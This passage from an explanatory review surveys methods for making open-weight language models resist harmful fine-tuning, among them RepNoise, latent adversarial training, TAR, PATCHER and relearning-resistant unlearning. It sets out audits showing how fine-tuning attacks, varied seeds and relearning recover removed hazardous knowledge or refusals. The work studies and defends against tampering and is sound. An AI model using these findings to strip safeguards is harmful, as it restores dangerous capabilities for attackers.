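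The rerouted model thus ended up less safe than the one it was meant to improve on. Tamirisa and colleagues don't explain why, and an average over five attacks is too little evidence to establish that rerouting makes tampering easier. But the comparison is fair, because both models had the same starting point, and it shows no sign that rerouting adds tamper resistance. When Che and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress biology knowledge, tampering likewise recovered most of the lost knowledge.

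The result is less surprising given that the rerouting loss depends on the activations the copy produces with its current weights. A copy gets the same score whether it would take one small update or thousands to return its harmful representations to their old direction. Rerouting is therefore good evidence that a model can gain jailbreak robustness with little loss of capability, but it can't settle how much capability a model loses by becoming tamper-resistant.

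### Representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise) was an attempt to make a model tamper-resistant with almost no loss of capability. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) aimed for a model that would be slow to learn harmful behaviour from fine-tuning, even on harmful examples unlike those the developer had used. They also wanted it to keep its ordinary abilities and remain easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes.

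They reasoned that other safety training leaves harmful information inside the model, where fine-tuning can quickly put it back to use. Their method tries to remove the information by minimizing a loss with three parts:

*L* = *L*(harmless) + α · *L*(noise) − β · *L*(harmful)

The first term is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and minimizing it preserves the model's abilities. The last term is the prediction error on harmful text, which training increases because of the minus sign. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise at each layer, and reducing it should leave little in those representations for an attacker to recover. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

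On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the reported capability losses were tiny.

| Test | Original | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Winogrande | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ARC-easy | 0.74 | 0.72 |

These tests don't require extended writing, so they could miss a loss of fluency. MT-Bench scores offer some reassurance. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the RepNoise model 6.2 out of 10, and another team measured the equivalent of 6.3 for the untouched Llama-2-7B-Chat on a shorter version of the test. The RepNoise model also remained useful for further training. After fine-tuning on five harmless tasks that turn data into text, it scored as well as the original on all of them.

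RepNoise also appeared to resist harmful fine-tuning well. The RepNoise team fine-tuned models on harmful questions and answers, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of their replies from 0 to 1. Across six attacks of different strengths, the original model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Additional refusal training gave no protection. The same method without the noise term also gave none, at least against the stronger attacks, so the noise appeared to be essential.

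When the team prevented RepNoise from changing the first ten layers, the protection disappeared, but preventing changes to layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. This suggests that a lasting safeguard has to alter how a model processes harmful text from the early layers on.

The team reported that stronger attacks could still defeat the method and that its success was sensitive to the training settings. It also failed when the attacker's harmful questions came from a different dataset than the one used to train the defence, which is a serious weakness because a developer can't choose an attacker's data.

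A re-evaluation later in 2024 found the resistance unreliable even within the original test. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues ran each of the RepNoise developers' attacks five times on the model those developers had released. The original figures fell within the range of results, but for two of the three attack strengths the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The worst run matters more than the average because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. When Qi and colleagues used their own implementation of the same attacks, the defence failed consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues also found an average attack success of 74.5% after fine-tuning the RepNoise model.

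The method lost a point on MMLU but only sometimes slowed an attacker, so the loss does not show how much capability tamper resistance sacrifices.

Later work by some of the same researchers also undermines the theory behind RepNoise. The 2024 paper argued that fine-tuning is least likely to restore harmful behaviour when the model's representations contain the least information about harmful inputs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the absence of this information can't by itself guarantee that harmful behaviour will return slowly.

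Models with identical behaviour can learn at different speeds. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights gives the same outputs with weights of 2 and 3 as with weights of 1 and 6, so any measure of the information in those outputs is also the same. But a small training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. For the same error, the product changes in proportion to 2² + 3² = 13 with the first pair and 1² + 6² = 37 with the second, so the model with weights of 1 and 6 learns almost three times as fast.

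The 2026 paper also constructs an extreme case, in which a representation contains no information about the correct answers but one step of fine-tuning restores the ability. The safeguard sets the weights of one layer to zero. That layer's output becomes constant and carries no information, but the layer still receives useful features from earlier layers and can quickly learn to use them again. RepNoise changes many layers, so this case doesn't describe how RepNoise fails. It does show that a developer can't certify resistance just by showing that harmful information is missing from a representation, and also has to show that fine-tuning will be slow.

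Casper and colleagues are similarly cautious about existing methods, but they leave open the possibility that tamper-resistance training would do better if it ran much longer or took place during the model's original pre-training.

### Latent adversarial training

Another way to alter harmful representations is latent adversarial training. During training, an optimizer makes small changes to the model's internal activations for a prompt, choosing the changes most likely to produce a harmful answer. The model learns to give the safe answer despite those changes. A limit on their size keeps the task possible, and separate training on harmless text helps preserve general ability.

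Let *f* be the part of the model that turns a prompt *x* into activations and *g* the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a change δ to the activations that minimizes the error between *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) and the harmful answer. With δ still in place, training then adjusts the model's weights to minimize the error between the output and the safe answer. This is meant to make the model resist many different prompts, since they must all act through its activations.

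In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) directly measured the extra capability lost by comparing latent adversarial training with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their robust version also included adversarial training on input embeddings, so the results reflect both methods together. Attack success is the average over plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak.

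| Version | MMLU | MT-Bench, single turn | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 8.39 | 19.6% |
| Further refusal training | 63.9% | 8.36 | 6.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.3% | 8.29 | 1.8% |

The combination scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU than refusal training did, and slightly lower on MT-Bench. In Zou and colleagues' tests, rerouting lowered the same model's MMLU score by only 0.6 points. The combination still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for refusal training. But Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write those requests in the style of their harmful ones, and the training data shared that style, so the test may reveal less over-refusal than the collections that Lu and colleagues used.

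The team's unlearning experiments test tampering directly, unlike its jailbreak experiments. The team removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without latent adversarial training, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning. Averaged over two unlearning methods, fine-tuning recovered 74.7% of the lost WMDP score without the adversarial training and 59.9% with it. Adding the adversarial training to RMU lowered the model's score by a further 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions.

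Latent adversarial training caused a small capability loss for a small gain in resistance, and the results varied considerably across three training runs. With RMU, fine-tuning raised the biology score to 50.3% without latent adversarial training and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors were about 6 and 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Sheshadri and colleagues describe relearning as surprisingly easy in all of their experiments. The attacker in their training changes only the activations for a single prompt, so the model is never trained to withstand changes to its weights.

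## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Developers can train a model to withstand changes to its weights by simulating attacks on it during training. They fine-tune a temporary copy on harmful data, measure how well the attack works, and adjust the original so the same attack would work less well. This is the most direct way to build tamper resistance into a finished model, but the best-known such method causes a large loss of capability.

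### Self-destructing models

The approach goes back to *Self-Destructing Models*, by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022). They wanted a model that would stay useful for its intended purpose but give an attacker no head start on a chosen harmful task. To measure the head start, they compared the best scores an attacker could reach by fine-tuning the released model and by training a randomly initialized network with the same data and effort. If the released model scores no higher, the attacker gains nothing from using it.

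Henderson and colleagues' algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop adjusts the model's starting weights to increase the attacker's error after those steps, while keeping the error low on a task the model should retain. This is a form of meta-learning, which chooses a model's starting weights according to how the model will respond to further training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to help a model learn new tasks quickly, but here it makes one task hard to learn.

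They tested the method on a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, using professional biographies. They trained the model to keep identifying people's professions but resist learning to identify their gender. Afterward, fine-tuning it on the gender task worked about as well as fine-tuning a randomly initialized network, even when the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough to block attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes gender information from the model's representations without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect.

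The model could still identify professions, but the outer loop had trained it on that task. The experiment therefore shows little about how much capability a general-purpose model would lose. Henderson and colleagues called it only a first step and recommended tests with larger models and stronger attackers.

### How TAR works

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which adapts the two loops to modern language models. They used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to protect two kinds of safeguard: removal of hazardous knowledge and refusal of harmful requests.

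For hazardous knowledge, the first stage adds an ordinary safeguard that an attacker could easily undo. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model to align its representations of hazardous text with those vectors. It also trains the model to predict harmless text, which limits the damage to other abilities.

The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It repeats these steps 750 times:

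1. Simulated attackers fine-tune temporary copies of the model for 64 steps.
2. At several points during each attack, the tamper-resistance loss measures how far the attacker has succeeded, using hazardous text that the attacker did not train on.
3. The retain loss measures how well the model, without any attack, has kept its ordinary abilities.
4. The attacked copies are no longer needed, and training adjusts the original weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

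Let θ stand for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. If *R* is the tamper-resistance loss and *K* the retain loss, training minimizes

λ₁ · E[*R*(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *K*(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attackers. The two constants set the balance between resistance and capability. The team set λ₂ to 1 for all three kinds of hazardous knowledge. They set λ₁ to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry.

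The retain loss has two parts:

*K*(θ) = prediction error on harmless text + ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

Here *h* is the model's representation of the harmless text, and *h*₀ is its representation of the same text before the second stage began. The loss therefore penalizes the model both for predicting harmless text badly and for representing it differently than before.

Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, because every update depends on the ones before it. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed change to the weights. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3. TAR calculates which way the weight should move from 2.3 to hinder the attacker, then moves the original weight of 2.0 in the same direction. TAR also treats points along one long attack as the results of several shorter attacks, so it doesn't have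 to simulate each one separately.

### Why TAR maximizes entropy

The obvious way to hinder an attacker is to maximize their prediction error, as Henderson and colleagues did. The error on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. This error grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training to increase it can become unstable.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found that this objective allowed a shortcut. The model learned to produce a very large error during the attacker's first few steps, but the error then fell quickly and stayed low, so an attacker would only have to continue training a little longer to get past the defense.

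TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy reaches its upper limit when every token is equally likely. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the limit is log(128,256), or about 11.8. At that point the correct token has a probability of 1 in 128,256, so the attacker's error is also about 11.8.

The training aims to keep the attacker's error high throughout the attack. By the end of training, entropy stayed high at all 64 simulated steps. In one test, the attacker's error stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, far longer than the attacks simulated in training. The same attack on a model with an older unlearning method reduced the error enough to recover the hazardous knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

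The choice of loss function also affected capability. When the team adapted Henderson's method to Llama-3 and capped the attacker's error to stabilize training, the biology version scored 49.1% on MMLU and 50.6% on WMDP after an average attack. TAR scored 54.7% and 35.2%, so it preserved more general knowledge and resisted attacks better. It also did better on both in chemistry and cybersecurity. The comparison suggests that Henderson's method could have resisted attacks as well without losing much of the capability it lost, though developers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival.

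### The capability loss in the developers' tests

The table compares TAR and RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU is an unlearning method with no special protection against fine-tuning, so it serves as a baseline for TAR's extra capability loss. The MMLU scores exclude subjects related to the knowledge being removed, and the last column is an average over at least 24 fine-tuning attacks in each domain.

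| Domain and version | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, original | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, original | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
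| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR scored 11.1 points lower than RMU on MMLU in biology and chemistry, and 6.1 points lower in cybersecurity. RMU lowered the original model's score by at most 1.5 points, so most of TAR's loss was in addition to the loss from RMU.

In return, TAR resisted the average fine-tuning attack much better than RMU did. After fine-tuning, the RMU biology model had 88% of the original model's margin over guessing, while the TAR model had 22%. The figures were 92% and 9% in chemistry, and 80% and 17% in cybersecurity.

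The team also tested parts of the biology safeguard separately, which helps show where the capability loss came from.

| Biology version | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| First stage only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Second stage only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both stages, λ₁ = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both stages, λ₁ = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

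TAR's first stage alone lowered MMLU by 7.6 points, although it provided little tamper resistance. RMU suppressed the same knowledge almost as well and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points, so a more precise first stage might have reduced TAR's capability loss. The team did not report a version of TAR that started from RMU.

With λ₁ set to 1, the complete method scored only 3.3 points lower than RMU on MMLU and still provided most of the resistance. Increasing λ₁ to 4 lowered MMLU by another 7.8 points, while the attacker's average score fell by only 4.7. This is direct evidence of a trade-off within TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues compare to the one between robustness and accuracy in image models. But the evidence covers two settings, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well the model trained with λ₁ at 1 would write.

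The measured effect on capability also depends on the baseline. The milder version scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU than the model after the first stage alone, probably because the second stage included more training on harmless text. If the first-stage model were the baseline, resistance training would seem to improve capability, but only because the first stage had reduced it so much.

Fine-tuning for harmless purposes remained possible. When the team trained the biology model on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The team also reported that when the safeguard withstood an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge score was low too. A harmless user whose data happened to include some restricted material could therefore end up with a badly damaged model.

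### The results for refusal

For refusal, Llama-3's existing refusal training replaces the first stage. The simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers. The tamper-resistance loss then uses direct preference optimization, a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers, to measure whether the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

| Version | MT-Bench | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
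|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

The extra capability loss is 1.8 points on MT-Bench, even after 100 further steps of ordinary instruction training, which the team added to make the model better at conversation.

The benefit was much smaller than for hazardous knowledge. Attacks still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time after fine-tuning, and the model became more than twice as vulnerable to jailbreaks before any tampering. The team suggested combining TAR with a safeguard against jailbreaks.

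The model's score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 after TAR, a loss of more than a fifth, which would be obvious to users. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that TAR largely preserved the model's ordinary abilities, since 6.3 is higher than the scores of some fairly capable open models, but that comparison is too generous.

### What the December 2024 audit found

Tamirisa's team released two versions of the biology model. The harmless text used to train the first accidentally included much of the biology the model was supposed to forget, and the team corrected this in the second. Qi and colleagues tested both versions on a much wider range of tasks in their study of durable safeguards.

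| Test | Original | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The drop in MMLU score was close to the developers' figures, but the second model lost almost all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems and more than half of its programming score. When asked how much a woman earns from selling eggs, it produced a few relevant words followed by fragments of code and of several languages. Some answers may have failed because they didn't follow the required format, but that can't explain such incoherent text.

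Even these scores are favourable to TAR, because the auditors tested each model with and without a special marker at the start of the prompt and reported the better result. The marker made little difference to the original model on most tests. With the less favourable format, the second TAR model scored zero on HumanEval, 0.2% on BBH and 2.3 on MT-Bench. This sensitivity to the marker may help explain why Che and colleagues measured an MT-Bench score of only 1.2 for their TAR model.

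MMLU missed most of this damage because the model doesn't have to write out an answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a damaged model gives B a probability of 0.2% and A, C and D 0.1% each. The evaluator counts the answer as correct because B is the most likely of the four. But if the model sampled its next token, it would write one of those letters only once in 200 attempts. Training that spreads probability over the whole vocabulary can therefore ruin a model's writing without changing the order of the four letters.

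Small errors also accumulate in the written answers that GSM8K and HumanEval require. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing a sensible token at each step, and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of writing 100 sensible tokens in a row.

### Damage to harmless biology and refusal

The auditors also checked whether removing knowledge of hazardous biology had damaged knowledge of ordinary biology. They asked 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers. Text with high perplexity is hard to predict and often not fluent.

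Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. In three other prompt formats, the second model's perplexity was between 45 and 92, while the original's was at most 6. In some examples, the second model answered basic biology questions with nonsense.

The second model suppressed hazardous biology knowledge more reliably than the first and scored higher on reasoning and programming, but it was worse at answering harmless biology questions. The damage to capability depended on how the training data separated what the model should forget from what it should keep.

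TAR also weakened the model's refusals in areas unrelated to biology, a loss of safety that capability tests alone would not detect. In the audit, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEx-PHI. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR may have undone some of the model's original refusal training.

### How dependable the resistance was

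TAR's resistance was also less dependable than its averages suggested. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, and the results varied widely. The published figures fell within the range, but the most successful run of each attack raised the biology score above 60%, not far below the original model's 71%.

Tamirisa's team found that they had missed this variation because a software library had overridden their random settings. Their tests therefore presented the attack data in orders already used in training. After they corrected the problem, resistance was consistent across runs for nearly all attacks of 500 steps but varied at 1,000 steps. The results in the tables above come from the corrected tests.

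Averages can also hide an attack that works reliably, which is the kind an attacker would choose. Most of the 28 attacks in the original evaluation were variations on the same basic attack, and only two belonged to one of the most effective kinds.

Resistance also depended on which attacks the training included. When the developers added one kind of attack that had defeated an earlier version, the model's average biology score after that kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average across all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that developers can correct a weakness if they find it before an attacker does.

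The auditors suspected that TAR worked partly by making fine-tuning unstable. In the attacks that failed, the first few updates were extremely large and may have broken the model. Attacks designed to avoid this instability succeeded much more consistently. Fine-tuning on text the model was supposed to retain could also recover most of the biology score, so the model must still have contained much of the hazardous knowledge.

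If much of TAR's resistance comes from instability, its capability loss is a poor guide to how much capability a model must lose to resist tampering. Some of the loss may come from making the model fragile, which doesn't remove the hazardous knowledge. But TAR didn't achieve full resistance even with this loss, so its results also don't show that a dependable safeguard would require a smaller one.

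Tamirisa and colleagues present TAR as the first demonstration that strong tamper resistance may be possible in open-weight language models, and they acknowledge the trade-off with capability. The auditors also credit it as an early effort that others may improve. Simulating longer attacks during training might help. When the developers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the model resisted for longer, which suggests that more computing could add some resistance. The developers did not report how this change affected capability.

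### Later methods that report smaller losses

Researchers have since tried several other ways of simulating an attacker. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) uses a second neural network to generate harmful changes to the model's weights, in the form of low-rank adapters like those used in circuit breaking. The second network learns to make the adapters more harmful, while the main model learns to stay safe with them in place.

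According to *Antidote(research paper)*, an author's summary of the work, AntiDote trains for safety and usefulness separately, and only the safety training has to overcome the harmful adapter. This is meant to keep the two goals from interfering with each other.

Sanyal and colleagues report a loss of less than 0.5% on tests including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The GSM8K result is especially encouraging because the damage from TAR showed up on that test. They also report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier methods across 52 attacks, but those attacks included jailbreaks and changes to activations as well as to weights, so the overall figure doesn't show how well the model resists fine-tuning.

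It is also uncertain whether these defences withstand attacks that change all of a model's weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that most earlier defences, including AntiDote, were designed mainly to resist fine-tuning that changes a limited set of weights. It introduces PATCHER, which simulates longer attacks on the full model.

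PATCHER first runs a harmful fine-tuning attack and records δ, the total change in the weights. It then trains the original model on safe answers using the loss

α · *L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · *L*(θ)

where *L* is the prediction error on safe answers and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains the model to stay safe when the harmful change is added, and the second trains it to be safe without the change. TAR simulates a new attack for every update to the original model, but PATCHER uses the same δ for up to 1,000 updates. In the main experiments, this made it practical to simulate attacks of 300 steps.

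The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning, averaged over three sets of requests. Each row is for fine-tuning with harmful examples from a different collection, and only the first collection was also used in PATCHER's simulated attacks.

| Source of the attacker's examples | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
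|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Second collection | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Third collection | 57.5% | 48.1% |

PATCHER protected the model substantially when the attacker's examples resembled the training examples, but much less against the third collection. TAR did worse than ordinary refusal training in all three cases, although the model was much smaller than the one TAR's developers had used.

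The comparison with refusal training would be a good measure of the extra capability loss if the main experiments tested general ability before an attack. They instead measure GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning on data that includes GSM8K problems. PATCHER preserved this accuracy, so the model could still learn mathematics, but it may already have lost other knowledge or become worse at writing before the fine-tuning.

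The clearer drawback is the extra computing. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for refusal training and 2.5 hours for TAR. Running the attack and defence stages at the same time reduced PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours but required more memory. Because this stage of training is short, the extra computing is a modest burden for a developer.

Increasing α made the model more resistant, and GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning stayed stable over a wide range of values. But when α was 1, so that training was based only on the attacked weights, the model sometimes became incoherent even before an attack. The main experiments used α = 0.5 to avoid this.

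*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes SEAM, a 2025 method that makes harmful fine-tuning backfire instead of trying to resist it. As its title indicates, the paper finds weaknesses in such defences, and it tests both SEAM and TAR. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) returns to the aim of self-destructing models and examines whether a released model can remain useful while resisting later attempts to teach it a particular capability.

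These methods make it more plausible that training against simulated attacks can damage capability less than TAR did. But their reported capability losses are hard to compare because studies of tamper resistance use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, as Hossain and colleagues point out.

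## Unlearning that withstands relearning

Training against simulated attacks is meant to stop an attacker from undoing a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, developers could instead use unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest. If this worked, an attacker would have nothing to recover. Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set like the one in circuit breaking. Relearning, which recovers the lost knowledge through a small amount of further training, defeats most unlearning methods.

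Unlearning can reduce capability in two ways that need separate tests. A model may lose harmless knowledge related to the hazardous topic, such as introductory virology, or it may get worse at something unrelated, such as arithmetic or writing. Some loss of related knowledge may be unavoidable, since a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack need many of the same facts. But there is no obvious reason why forgetting virology should make a model worse at arithmetic, so a loss of unrelated skills suggests the method is imprecise.

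### RMU and its effect on capability

Many later methods build on RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with the WMDP test itself. RMU scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text by minimizing this loss:

*L* = ‖*h*(forget text) − *c* · *u*‖² + α · ‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²

Here *h* is the representation at one chosen layer of the model in training, and *h*₀ is the representation at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector *u* is a random direction fixed throughout training, and *c* sets how far the forget term pushes representations along it. The forget term moves the representation of every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The retain term penalizes any change to the representations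 of retained text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only three neighbouring layers, which keeps the computation small enough for large models.

An early version of the method, CUT, used a different target. It compared the model's representations of two prompts, one describing the model as a novice in a hazardous subject and the other as an expert, and pushed its representations of hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice. The table gives CUT's results on two chat models.

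| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

The loss was small on Zephyr-7B, but Yi-34B had a more noticeable loss of 3.9 points on MMLU and half a point on MT-Bench. Less precise methods did far worse. LLMU, an older method, lowered Zephyr's MMLU score to 45.2% and its MT-Bench score to 1.00, yet the model still scored 59.5% on hazardous biology.

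The MMLU average understates the loss in subjects close to the hazardous material. Among these subjects, Li and colleagues found that the model lost its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, while general biology and computer science held up much better. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a subject that falls from 50% to guessing lowers the average by only 0.4 points.

The choice of retain set helps explain this damage. The team used general Wikipedia articles, which did little to protect the model's knowledge of virology. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but the method worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because training on closely related text could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. They also decided not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general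 capability.

### Why relearning succeeds

A model with a low WMDP score no longer picks the right answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test to distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge.

They define erasure with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose the training data had given the year as 1949. If unlearning had erased the fact, nobody could tell from the weights after unlearning which year the model had learned. Formally, the mutual information between those weights and the answer would be zero.

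Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a large model's weights, so evaluators use a test to approximate it. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another and randomly divide them into two groups, T and V. The developer trains the model to unlearn both groups. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T alone, and the evaluators test it on V. Because T contains none of the answers to V, any improvement on V must come from knowledge still in the weights.

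Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which increases prediction error on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pre-training, fine-tuning the unlearned models on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

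That ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, roughly four-fifths of the original margin over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Unlearning had probably taught the model to withhold or scramble a whole category of answers, so reversing this for some facts reversed it for the others.

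The same study found that facts a model had learned through recent fine-tuning were easier to erase than facts from pre-training. Tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well unlearning works.

These results also show the limits of examining a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to find hazardous knowledge in their unlearned model's activations, and the probes failed. But a probe can only find information that reaches the activations, and Deeb and Roger note that people could still extract the knowledge from such models with jailbreaks.

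Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey the field up to mid-2026 and distinguish three outcomes. A model may merely stop expressing the knowledge, its representations of the knowledge may weaken, or it may truly forget, becoming equivalent to a model retrained without the forget set. No family of methods they review achieves true forgetting. That standard is demanding, and a safeguard could fall short of it and still make relearning difficult, which is what the methods below attempt.

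### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. They adapt sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that researchers originally developed to help models generalize. Their training solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of *F*(θ + δ) ] + λ · *K*(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, *F* is the forget loss, which is low when unlearning has worked, and *K* is the retain loss. The change δ plays the role of the attacker. It is the change of length at most ρ that does most to undo the unlearning.

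Finding the worst δ exactly would be slow, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. Calculate the gradient *g* of the forget loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction, to θ + ρ · *g*/‖*g*‖.
3. Calculate the forget update at this shifted position.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there, together with an ordinary update for the retain loss.

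For small ρ, this is close to minimizing *F*(θ) + ρ‖*g*‖. The extra term penalizes steepness, so training favours weights where the forget loss is fairly flat and a small amount of fine-tuning changes it little. SAM approximates an attack with a single step, while TAR simulates dozens of fine-tuning steps.

The team added SAM to three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B: gradient difference, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as rejected answers. The attacker fine-tuned each model on a few passages from the forget set. The last three columns give WMDP biology scores after relearning.

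| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology before relearning | 20 passages, one pass | 20 passages, three passes | 60 passages, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

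SAM itself had little effect on MMLU, so the added resistance to relearning caused little loss of general capability. SAM lowered the score by 2 points with NPO, raised it by 3 with gradient difference and left it unchanged with RMU.

The total loss in MMLU was much larger. Li and colleagues measured 58.5% for the untouched Zephyr-7B, so NPO had already lowered the score by about 14 points before SAM was added. RMU preserved MMLU well, but SAM gave it little protection against relearning. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can change all 32. A developer using these methods therefore had to choose between a capable model that relearned almost immediately and a less capable one that relearned somewhat more slowly.

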